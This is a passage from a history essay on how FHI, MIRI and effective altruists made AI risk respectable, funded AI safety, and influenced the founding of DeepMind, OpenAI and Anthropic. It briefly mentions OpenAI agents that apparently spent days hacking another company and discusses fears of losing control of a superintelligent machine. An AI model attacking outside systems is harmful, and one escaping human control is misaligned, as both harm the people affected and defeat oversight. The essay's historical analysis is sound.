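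In the institute's final report, Sandberg claims that FHI pioneered the systematic study of existential risk, helped make technical AI safety a credible field and, with *Superintelligence*, helped start a worldwide conversation about AI. He also lists basic concepts "originally invented at FHI", but Bostrom had published on two of them, existential risk and "astronomical waste", before the institute opened in 2005. Astronomical waste is Bostrom's term for the value that humanity loses by delaying its expansion into space.

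Elsewhere Sandberg is more modest about FHI's share of the credit, and he leaves the question of how good the institute was for the future. He quotes an unnamed member who doubted that anyone could copy FHI's structure, but thought FHI had helped whoever came next by proving that such an institute could exist and by giving legitimacy to the subjects it studied.

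## How effective altruism made AI risk a priority and paid for it

By 2015 AI risk had become a respectable academic subject, but the work still needed funding. In 2014, FHI and MIRI had done almost all of it on a combined $1.75 million, according to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026.

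Effective altruists supplied much of the money for that growth, but they hadn't started the field. The man who later directed most of their AI grants declined to support it for several years.

### Comparing whole problems

Effective altruists often combine the three tests of cause prioritization by multiplying them, with importance under the name of scale:

good done per extra dollar = *S* × *T* × *N*

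- *S*, scale, is the good done by solving 1% of the problem.
- *T*, tractability, is the percentage of the problem that 1% more resources would solve.
- *N*, neglectedness, is the percentage that an extra dollar adds to the resources.

Because the terms multiply, a very high score on one can make up for a low score on another. AI risk scored high on neglectedness. In 2014 an extra $1 million would have increased spending on AI safety by 57%, whereas the same sum adds 0.1% to a field with a $1 billion budget. AI risk also scored high on scale, for anyone who accepted the argument that it could kill everyone. It was weakest on tractability, since nobody knew how much of the risk a bigger budget would remove.

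Effective altruists handle this uncertainty as the Sequences taught, by multiplying what is at stake by its probability. They call the result expected value.

Suppose a donor can give $10 million either to a proven malaria charity that saves a life for every $5,000 or to an AI safety project. The charity would save 2,000 people. Suppose also that AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, and that the project would lower this to 0.999%. That reduction of one in 100,000 would save an expected 80,000 lives, 40 times as many as the charity, although the project would almost certainly save nobody. Its expected benefit would match the charity's even if it lowered the risk by only one in four million. If future generations are counted, as in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", an even smaller reduction would be enough.

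The standard objection is that nobody can measure such a reduction. If the project lowers the risk by one in 100 million, it saves 80 expected lives and the malaria charity is 25 times better. No experiment could show which figure is right. Anyone could also make a project look better than a proven charity by describing a big enough disaster. Yudkowsky called this problem "Pascal's Mugging", after an imaginary stranger who demands your wallet and threatens something so terrible that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing the wallet over.

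Defenders reply that they don't rely on tiny chances of disaster. Staff at FHI and MIRI generally tried to show that their main scenarios had a probability of at least 1%, or at least 10%. This is a good answer about how likely disaster is, but not about how likely any one grant is to prevent it. That chance is small, like the chance that a single vote decides an election. Many small contributions can still add up to success, but AI safety lacks an election's known rules and final count.

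The calculation is better for deciding which causes to investigate than for deciding where to give. Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to take the example literally, which would mean giving nothing to malaria work. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient Giving would give $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations between 2026 and 2028, including $2 billion to expand malaria work.

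### Karnofsky turns MIRI down

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell in 2007 and later led Open Philanthropy, is a useful case for judging what effective altruism contributed. He already compared causes for a living and had known the arguments about AI since 2007, but he did not fund AI safety until years later, so knowing how to compare causes and knowing the arguments were not enough.

Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog in June 2010 that AI brought enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the discussion off (GiveWell (2010)). But he didn't think MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, was a good place for donors' money. The following year he questioned Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, who defended MIRI, and GiveWell (2011) published the transcript. In it, Tallinn quoted a Google developer who had urged AI developers at an Oxford conference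 to listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right", but Karnofsky remained doubtful.

GiveWell's readers kept asking about MIRI, and on 11 May 2012 Karnofsky answered them at length on LessWrong. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), he declined to recommend the institute. He thought its arguments were poorly made and might increase the danger if people accepted them. He saw no particular evidence that its staff were suited to their task, and he suspected that it would do more for its mission with less money. He also rejected the argument, common among its supporters, that an infinitesimal chance of MIRI being right was reason enough to give, and noted that MIRI's own leaders rejected it too.

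Karnofsky's main technical objection was that MIRI had ignored the difference between an agent and a tool. An agent works out which action would best achieve its goal and then takes it. A tool does the same calculation but shows a person the answer. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and it has no motive to trick the driver into taking it. Karnofsky thought that almost all software worked like this, and that a superhuman tool would be far safer than an agent and could even help people work out how to build a safe agent.

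Karnofsky was more pessimistic than MIRI about its plan to build an agent with good goals. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent people had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. So he already accepted that a superintelligent agent would be extremely dangerous, but he disagreed with MIRI about whether anyone needed to build one and whether MIRI could help.

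Yudkowsky replied in the LessWrong comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that calling a system a tool doesn't make its mathematics much easier to get right. A systems administrator added that once a program answers questions reliably, people let it act by itself because they don't want to approve every step. That prediction has held up well. By 2026 OpenAI was running agents that spent several days hacking another company, Hugging Face.

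MIRI conceded much of the criticism of its management. Luke Muehlhauser, its new director, had phoned the institute's advisers when he took over, and most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He agreed that Karnofsky's objections were either correct or ones MIRI hadn't clearly answered in print.

### What changed his mind

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, announced on 6 September 2016 that he had gone from sceptic to advocate. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains what had held him back. He had assumed that any important subject has experts, and that if the experts on AI weren't endorsing MIRI, they probably had strong arguments against it that they hadn't bothered to publish. Several things persuaded him otherwise:

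- After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. He gathered that most of their colleagues were uninterested in the risk or afraid of seeming unserious, and that they often had no concrete reason for dismissing it.
- The reaction to *Superintelligence* in 2014 changed his view more dramatically than anything else. He had skimmed the book before publication, thought its message much like MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it won praise from public figures, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem. Friends told him that many of its points were new to their colleagues in AI.
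- He didn't find the book's critics convincing, and none of the AI researchers among them used his argument about tools and agents.
- Reports from the Puerto Rico conference in early 2015 convinced him that AI researchers had no hidden counterarguments. The open letter mattered less to him, because it was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom.
- He learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results. It made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools. Modern systems also seemed much harder to inspect than he had hoped.
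- MIRI became better run.
- He grew more confident in effective altruists and in speculative projects that take a long time to show results.

By early 2015 Karnofsky thought the risk was real and that no academic field had the relevant expertise. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about it than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

Karnofsky still didn't know whether to fund the work. The publicity that had persuaded him might have persuaded other donors too, which would have made the cause less neglected just as he came to believe in it. In 2015 Open Philanthropy helped pay for the Future of Life Institute's research grants and hired Daniel Dewey, previously at FHI, to survey the field. Karnofsky also changed his mind about how soon AI might transform society. In 2016 he called the cause an outstanding opportunity for a philanthropist.

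### What he thought of effective altruists

Karnofsky's opinion of the people who had told him about AI risk changed separately. In 2007 these people included Michael Vassar, later MIRI's president, and Carl Shulman, who pointed him to Bostrom's work on existential risk. He enjoyed *Overcoming Bias* and liked the way they argued. But few of their accomplishments impressed him, and some of them seemed difficult to work with. Their arguments went from a few simple premises to extraordinary conclusions with little investigation in between.

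By 2016 he considered effective altruists the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a peer group. One of the biggest reasons was that he now thought they had been early to notice the importance of AI risk. Open Philanthropy had also applied its three tests to many causes between 2013 and 2015, and most of those popular with effective altruists, such as farm animal welfare and preparing for pandemics, did very well. He was particularly impressed by Shulman's wide knowledge and critical reading.

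His social circle also had some influence, though he considered it a relatively minor factor. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI before joining Open Philanthropy. He still objected to many of the movement's ideas and to some of its organizations, but Open Philanthropy began making grants to help the movement grow, with Beckstead in charge.

### Standing first, money second

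Karnofsky's account suggests that AI risk gained academic standing before it gained large grants. People close to Yudkowsky gave him the argument in 2007, and he spent eight years waiting for somebody with credentials to confirm or refute it. He recommended large grants only after AI researchers responded to Bostrom's book, which he thought made much the same case more clearly and carefully. This fits the claim that FHI made AI risk respectable, and the grants were one large practical result.

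In June 2014, before *Superintelligence* came out, Karnofsky had already written that AI risk was probably being neglected without good reason, and that he hoped to make it a priority if so. Without the book, he might have reached the same decision a year or two later. His account of his own thinking is also from memory, though his posts from 2010 and 2012 confirm his early doubts.

Karnofsky credits much of the early attention to AI risk to "people in the effective altruism community". He explains that he means a particular group, whom he also calls "pre-effective-altruists" and whose writing he associates mainly with *Overcoming Bias* and LessWrong. Some of this work was done years before effective altruism had a name, and most historians of the subject would call many of these people rationalists. His statement is good evidence that this group gave AI risk early attention, but poor evidence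 that effective altruism, as distinct from LessWrong or FHI, deserves the credit.

Karnofsky became more favourable to effective altruism partly because AI risk had turned out to be a serious subject, whereas in the usual account effective altruists persuaded donors to care about AI. He says his better opinion of the movement also made him trust its arguments more.

### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy first funded FHI indirectly. Through the Future of Life Institute, it and Musk paid for FHI's centre for AI strategy, which opened after the Puerto Rico conference. Open Philanthropy then gave FHI direct grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times what FHI had received from its four main groups of funders in the decade to 2016, but Oxford froze hiring in 2020, which limited what the institute could do with the money.

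The table gives other examples. The figures for 2026 come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and the earlier ones come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*.

| Recipient | What it does | Grant | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Russell's academic centre at Berkeley | $11 million over five years | 2021 |
| Epoch AI | Tracks and forecasts AI progress | $6.9 million | 2023 |
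| Center for AI Safety | Research and public advocacy | $4 million | 2023 |
| Epoch AI | Renewal | $68 million over three years | 2026 |
| Redwood Research | Technical research on controlling AI | Over $70 million over two years | 2026 |
| Resolution | New alignment research organization | $160 million | 2026 |

MIRI received grants too, despite the 2012 critique. Other money went to training programmes, fellowships in government and, most controversially, OpenAI.

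*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at about $336 million by the start of 2025, or 12% of everything it had given. The figure depends heavily on what counts as AI safety. Coefficient Giving reports $168 million for technical research, security and building up the field in 2024 alone, and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 it committed $352 million.

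Its share of the field's funding is harder to establish, because no source uses the same definition for every year. These shares are calculated from the available totals:

| Year | Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving | Total used for comparison | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | None | $1.75 million spent by FHI and MIRI | 0% |
| 2023 | $46 million | $80 million from the three main charitable funds | 57% |
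| 2025 | $400 million | About $550 million from charitable funders | 73% |
| 2026 (expected) | $1 billion | About $1.8 billion from charitable funders | 56% |

The last two rows use estimates from *AI safety funder bulletin*, which says some money may be counted twice when one funder gives through another. The 2023 share falls to about 41% if the total includes the $32 million a year that four AI companies may have been spending on safety teams. Even with these uncertainties, one funder has supplied more than half of the charitable money in recent years. Its share is expected to fall in 2026 because of new donors, including the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI and may give $250 million.

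AI safety's share of the funder's budget has also grown. Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, about a third of it to AI safety. Most of the total still came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, although Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports over $200 million from other donors.

### Donors who came earlier

Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* names the investor Peter Thiel as MIRI's lead donor in the years before Open Philanthropy existed. It gives no amount, but the whole field was so small that his donations can't have been large by later standards. They may still have mattered a great deal. Yudkowsky admitted in 2012 that he had lacked the ability to run MIRI, and that it survived long enough to find a competent director only because donors kept funding it.

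Tallinn has given for much longer. By 2011 he was publicly defending MIRI, and his Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began in 2019, had given about $53 million to AI safety by the start of 2025. That makes him the second-largest regular donor of the period. Yudkowsky's arguments seem to have influenced him more than any comparison between AI risk and causes such as malaria, so his interest is better credited to the rationalists than to effective altruism.

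Other money came from people who had got rich from cryptocurrency. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, several of them gave to MIRI when prices rose in 2017. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million, almost nine times its 2016 budget, and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave it $4 million. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million that year, about twice what Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety by the start of 2025.

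Sam Bankman-Fried, effective altruism's most prominent donor after Dustin Moskovitz, funded the FTX Future Fund with money from his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. The fund awarded an estimated $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, and some recipients had to return the money.

### Founder or adopter

Early budgets show that effective altruists did not create the AI safety field, though they sometimes speak as though they did. When FHI and MIRI were doing nearly all the work, neither depended on Open Philanthropy, and they had already written the articles that shaped how later researchers thought about the problem. Spending then rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organizations had AI safety programmes. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* attributes the 2015 increase mostly to MIRI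 and to researchers in industry, and much of the 2016 increase to grants from the Future of Life Institute, for which Musk was the main donor.

The case that effective altruism contributed to awareness of AI risk is much stronger from 2017 onward. Campos and Schiff describe Open Philanthropy as the field's main grantmaker and think the effect of its large, steady funding is hard to overstate. The money supported students, conferences, independent researchers and new organizations, as well as FHI and MIRI. Campos and Schiff's chapter dates FHI's founding two years too early and *Superintelligence* one year too early, so its dates are less reliable than its account of the funding.

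They also describe a change in ideas. MIRI tended to think that making AI safe was extremely hard and that AI might advance in a sudden leap. The people around Open Philanthropy expected more gradual progress and thought that experiments on existing systems could help. Researchers who shared that view found it easier to get funding. This made the field more practical and closer to the AI companies, but some critics complain that it became a near-monoculture.

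Without effective altruists, AI safety would still have had donors. Musk, Tallinn and the cryptocurrency investors gave enough to support dozens of researchers. But Musk's main gift was a single sum, and the cryptocurrency donations depended on market prices. Doctoral students and university departments need to know they will still have funding in three years, and Open Philanthropy could offer that. Without Open Philanthropy, the field would therefore probably still have existed, but it would have been smaller and less stable between about 2017 and 2023.

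An extra dollar probably deserves less credit today, because money is no longer so scarce. A Coefficient Giving employee wrote in May 2026, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that hiring one fewer person to assess grants usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A commenter doubted this and named five organizations that could each use another $10 million, but both agree that there are donors willing to pay.

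Much of the new money will come from fortunes made in AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expected these fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Anthropic has since gone public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn also have much of their wealth in AI, so a crash in the industry could shrink the budgets of the people who monitor it.

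## How AI risk reached the AI companies

Some of the people who made fortunes from AI were worried about AI risk before they started their companies. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each had founders who took the danger seriously, and each got early money or introductions from people close to MIRI or effective altruism. These ties are the most striking evidence of the three groups' influence, and the main reason some members think their groups made the danger worse.

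### DeepMind

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, brought concern about AI risk to the company. He finished a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines in 2008, and the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize for it. In *What just happened?* (2026), a series about the AI safety field's mistakes, Richard Ngo describes Legg as an early LessWronger who had given talks about AI risk. Legg met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer who was studying the brain, at University College London. They founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010.

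The company's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a person can. Legg told TIME that he would often bring up AGI's risks and how soon it might arrive to see how people reacted, since many found the subject "completely bonkers". He thought it was important for people to be comfortable thinking beyond what AI could do at the time. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, ahead of engineered diseases.

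Legg's connections also helped DeepMind find its first major investor. *Book Review*, an essay in the newsletter Millicosm about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, describes how the two founders went to America to raise money. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, MIRI's annual conference, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, who invested.

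Yudkowsky's introduction clearly helped, but may not have been necessary. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Thiel funded the conference. Hassabis has said that he and Legg went hoping to reach Thiel, and that he used his short time with him to talk about chess, which Thiel also played. They might have reached him without Yudkowsky, but it is harder to think of another event in 2010 where a rich investor would have been listening to talks about AGI.

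Thiel's reasons for investing had little to do with safety. A LessWrong *Book review* of the same biography reports that he was comfortable backing DeepMind partly because hardly anyone else would have. By late 2012 he had stopped investing in the company because he thought it had become too expensive and too mainstream. Jaan Tallinn, another early investor, was much closer to Yudkowsky's view and hoped that investors like him could make AI companies more careful.

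Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", in Mallaby's words. He wanted to understand nature, as Newton and Einstein had, and he thought AI would help him do it. But he shared one idea with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that AI would be safest if a single project built it. He imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre, much like the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb.

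FHI played a smaller part. Hassabis discussed the risk at its 2011 conference, but DeepMind already existed by then. Effective altruism didn't yet have a name. Of the three groups, the rationalists have by far the best claim to have influenced DeepMind's founding, mainly through Legg and the Summit.

### OpenAI

Elon Musk had also invested in DeepMind. He tried to buy the company in 2014 and lost to Google, which Hassabis chose largely because it could supply enough computing power. That summer Musk read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and tweeted that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He had also argued at a party with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. Musk was appalled that someone with that view might control the technology.

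DeepMind then tried to involve Musk in its safety work. It invited him and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, to its safety board's meeting at SpaceX. They listened to DeepMind's plans and afterwards backed a rival. Mallaby writes that they had "double-crossed" Hassabis, who had hoped to keep the best researchers on one team.

Sam Altman had come to the subject through some of the same people. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, Holden Karnofsky, and Dario Amodei, a researcher who later led much of OpenAI's work. So when OpenAI began in December 2015, its leaders already knew the arguments and some of the people who made them.

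Emails released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI give a better idea of the founders' motives than their later interviews. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he suggested, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In September 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, reminded Musk that he feared Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They said that they shared Musk's fear, and that it would also be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator.

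Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared that whoever built a superintelligent machine would lose control of it, in which case it hardly matters who the builder is. Musk and Altman also feared that the wrong person would keep control, which is a reason to build the machine first. A reader could accept everything in *Superintelligence* and reach either conclusion.

A commenter on the opening post of Ngo's *What just happened?* recalls Yudkowsky saying in an interview that he did his "crying in 2015", and takes this to mean that he lost hope after OpenAI was founded.

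In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". He added that Yudkowsky might at some point deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for speeding up AGI, which Yudkowsky had spent two decades warning against. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) puts this more strongly, describing Yudkowsky as someone Altman thinks deserves a Nobel Prize.

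Altman knew that this would annoy Yudkowsky, one of his company's fiercest critics, and his main claim is hard to believe. Geoffrey Hinton and the other inventors of modern neural networks surely did more. Altman's examples are better evidence. His DeepMind example matches what Mallaby found about the Singularity Summit. In his OpenAI example, he is describing a decision he made himself, though much of Yudkowsky's influence on OpenAI probably came through Bostrom's book, which Altman had praised.

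### A seat on the board

Effective altruists had little to do with founding OpenAI, but they soon became involved in running it. *Timeline of AI safety* lists two grants that Open Philanthropy made in 2017, $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the larger grant.

Open Philanthropy said that OpenAI didn't mainly need the money. *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* quotes its explanation that it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI. Still, Open Philanthropy provided roughly a fifth of the OpenAI nonprofit's funding, based on OpenAI's later report that the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

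The explanation also disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing this, but a funder with so many personal ties to a company was badly placed to judge it. Fowler thinks the grant was a terrible decision. He argues that people who face no consequences for bad decisions have no reason to make better ones, and he wants outsiders to review every major decision that Karnofsky and Christiano took part in.

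Defenders of the grant say that $30 million was a low price for a board seat at what became the world's best-known AI company, and that the grant made OpenAI focus more on safety. Critics say it gave effective altruists the impression that OpenAI was a good place to work. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured either.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year, and in November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with them. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner gave up her seat. The board had the legal power to remove the head of the company, but it could not uphold its decision against employees and investors who wanted him back.

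### Anthropic

Anthropic's ties to effective altruism were much closer. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded the company in 2021. Dario had been an early signatory of Giving What We Can's pledge, and Daniela had married Karnofsky. Tallinn led the first investment round, worth $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried led a second round of $580 million, of which his companies provided about $500 million.

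Almost all the money Anthropic raised before ChatGPT came in rounds led by people with a declared interest in AI risk. The founders had built GPT-3, then the world's most impressive language model, so ordinary investors would probably have backed them too, but might have pressed harder for a product. Anthropic had a chatbot in 2022 and chose not to release it before ChatGPT, which Ngo counts in its favour.

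Anthropic's restraint may have achieved very little. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its own chatbot.

Anthropic has since kept its distance from effective altruism. In 2025, a few months after Karnofsky joined the company's staff, Daniela Amodei told *Wired* that she was no expert on effective altruism, didn't identify with the term and thought it somewhat outdated. She may well not think of herself as an effective altruist, and few companies would have wanted the label after Bankman-Fried's fraud, but people linked to the movement paid for Anthropic's first two years.

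### From credit to blame

In January 2023, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong through Lightcone Infrastructure, was closing a Berkeley office that Lightcone had provided for people working on AI risk. He told them his doubts about the influence of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* quotes the main one, which was that these communities had played "a pretty substantial role in the founding" of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he would feel better about a world without any of the three. He was unsure about this, but he thought the communities had made advanced AI arrive sooner.

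Habryka also noticed that hearing about the risk seemed to make many people excited about AGI rather than more hesitant, and that some went off to build it. People worried about AI had produced a large fraction of the progress towards AGI. He thought this was somewhat more likely to be a real effect than a result of communities open to strange ideas attracting unusually capable people, who would have done well at AI research anyway.

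The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes *Marginal Revolution*, quoted Habryka to congratulate the communities. He called their influence "truly remarkable" and wrote that everyone should respect it, even those who disagree with the communities. He called those who warn of doom "the greatest accelerationists" in practice. He also argued that interest in AI safety is inseparable from progress in AI, because without progress there would be no real interest in safety.

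Cowen and Habryka agree on what happened but disagree about whether it was good. Their agreement shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence, because Cowen was responding to Habryka's account and offered no history of his own. Cowen's point about progress and safety fits donors like Karnofsky, who waited for AI researchers to take the subject seriously, but not Yudkowsky or Bostrom, who wrote about safety when AI could do very little.

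### What the safety researchers built

In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that safety researchers also sped up AI by making several of the technical advances behind modern chatbots, usually while describing the work as safety research.

His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model trained only on internet text is good at continuing a passage but often fails to follow instructions. In RLHF, people compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is then trained to produce answers the second scores highly. Christiano, Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike developed the method as a step towards supervising machines cleverer than their supervisors. OpenAI then used it to make a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, and later ChatGPT.

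Christiano has argued that RLHF wasn't very important to ChatGPT, because OpenAI could have got much the same effect by training the model on examples of good conversations. Ngo finds this hard to believe. He points out that OpenAI's testers preferred a small model trained with RLHF to one over 100 times its size trained without it. That result shows that the method made models much more pleasant to use, but not how long the industry would have taken to find RLHF, or a substitute, without these four people.

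The other examples follow the same pattern:

- At OpenAI, Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialized chips, partly on the grounds that safety researchers needed a stronger model to study.
- WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, attracted safety researchers because a model that looks things up might be more honest. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".
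- Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where Hassabis doubted that a machine could learn enough from language alone. Irving persuaded his new colleagues that they were falling behind, and in 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.
- Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose chatbot as a laboratory for safety research. Ngo objects that the company was inventing the thing it then proposed to make safe.

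Ngo worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, so he saw some of this himself. He admits that money and prestige were a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and that he once strongly downvoted a LessWrong post criticizing the companies because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. But much of his account rests on what he recalls or heard from colleagues, and he often has to guess whether someone believed their own justification.

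One such justification was the "overhang". If companies hold back from training large models while chips keep getting cheaper, the first to train one can use all the spare computing power at once, and AI may leap ahead before anybody is ready. It could be safer to advance now, in smaller steps. Ngo thinks people applied this argument to whatever they already wanted to speed up, and assumed that something else would limit progress later. Altman told him that faster progress would reduce the overhang, then made plans to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase it.

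### Rationalists, effective altruists and bad strategy

Ngo blames the three groups unequally. He admires the early rationalists for their original thinking about intelligence, but thinks the trouble came with "EA-style thinking", by which he means choosing research for its expected effects on the world. Safety researchers had long hoped to advance safety faster than AI, but this was a background consideration for MIRI. Once effective altruists became influential, he argues, people had to justify their work by its consequences, and a clever person can nearly always imagine a future in which their preferred project helps.

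He adds that the field was too polite to expose such reasoning. People were afraid to criticize anyone powerful and gave Altman the benefit of the doubt for years. Scott Alexander objected to OpenAI's plans early on, but Ngo found very few other public discussions from before ChatGPT about whether to challenge the companies.

The people in Ngo's account don't fall neatly into separate groups. Christiano, for example, had been active on LessWrong since 2010. Ngo may be right about how researchers justified their work after 2015, but the rationalists had helped DeepMind get started well before then.

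Wei Dai, the programmer who had helped correct the mailing-list history, made a different objection in the comments on *What just happened?*. He thought Ngo had given too little weight to how bad people in general, and MIRI in particular, are at strategy. For years MIRI had planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI itself, with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. If Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016 instead of funding OpenAI the next year, the money would have funded that attempt.

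Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai replied that MIRI had stated the plan around 2013, that he could find no clear retraction, and that a former MIRI researcher had told him about efforts to recruit people for a serious push towards AGI. This evidence is suggestive, but much weaker than a document from 2016 would be.

Ngo's better reply was that MIRI's plan "failed gracefully". Its first step was to solve basic theoretical problems about how an intelligent agent should reason. MIRI never solved them, so it never got as far as building anything dangerous. Another commenter agreed that MIRI's attempt hadn't made the world noticeably worse, whereas some writers he admired thought that Open Philanthropy's funding of OpenAI had. The comparison of results is fair, but it doesn't settle Dai's point about judgment, because MIRI may have avoided doing harm simply because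 it failed and had far less money.

### Whether the companies would have arisen anyway

How much credit or blame the three groups deserve depends on what would have happened without them. Their defenders can point out that much of the AI industry developed without them. Google had its own deep learning team by 2011 and hired Hinton in 2013. Facebook offered more than Google for DeepMind, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg didn't seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design used in GPT and nearly all later language models.

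The three companies also aren't three separate results. Altman wanted OpenAI so that Google, which owned DeepMind, wouldn't be the first to develop advanced AI, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. If DeepMind had run out of money in 2011, there might have been no OpenAI in 2015 and no Anthropic in 2021. A historian could trace all three to one conversation at the Singularity Summit, but it would be wrong to give that conversation full credit for everything the companies did in the next 15 years, because their work also depended on thousands of engineers and many billions of dollars from Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

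Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer isn't convinced, and notes that countries have agreed to limit nuclear weapons even when they were more hostile to each other than America and China are now. He also finds that most of Mallaby's own evidence suggests Musk and Altman started the race for reasons unrelated to China.

Calling the race inevitable is also a problem because Altman used the same argument in his 2015 email as a reason to join it. Ngo calls this "jumping down the slippery slope", which means helping to bring about an outcome by treating it as so certain that adding to it hardly matters. If each founder acts on the belief that somebody else will build AGI, the belief can come true even if it was false at first.

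Some people who accept that safety researchers sped up AI still think the result was better than the alternative. One commenter on Ngo's series argues that Anthropic has done more good safety research than whichever company would otherwise be in its place, and that the world now has a leading AI company that would probably support a pause. Another doubts that there was a better strategy, arguing that making AI more capable was always easier than making it safe, and that telling people how important AGI could be was bound to make some of them race to build it.

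If that commenter is right, the three groups could hardly have made people aware of AI risk without also speeding up AI. Most plausibly, these particular companies would not exist without them, and useful chatbots arrived a few months to a few years earlier than they otherwise would have. Google already had the transformer and the chips, so a larger effect is difficult to defend. But Google also had its own chatbots in 2021 and released them to the public only after ChatGPT, which is hard to explain if the effect was smaller.

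Hinton's motives also suggest that AI would have kept advancing without any of the three groups. Mallaby describes Hinton telling Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research anyway, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but in truth "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

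## How AI risk reached governments and the public

In October 2016, the Obama White House published a report on the future of AI. It discussed the idea of an intelligence explosion and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". Seven years later, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England, warning that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. People in all three groups had worked for that change, but ChatGPT was also released during those seven years.

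### Britain before ChatGPT

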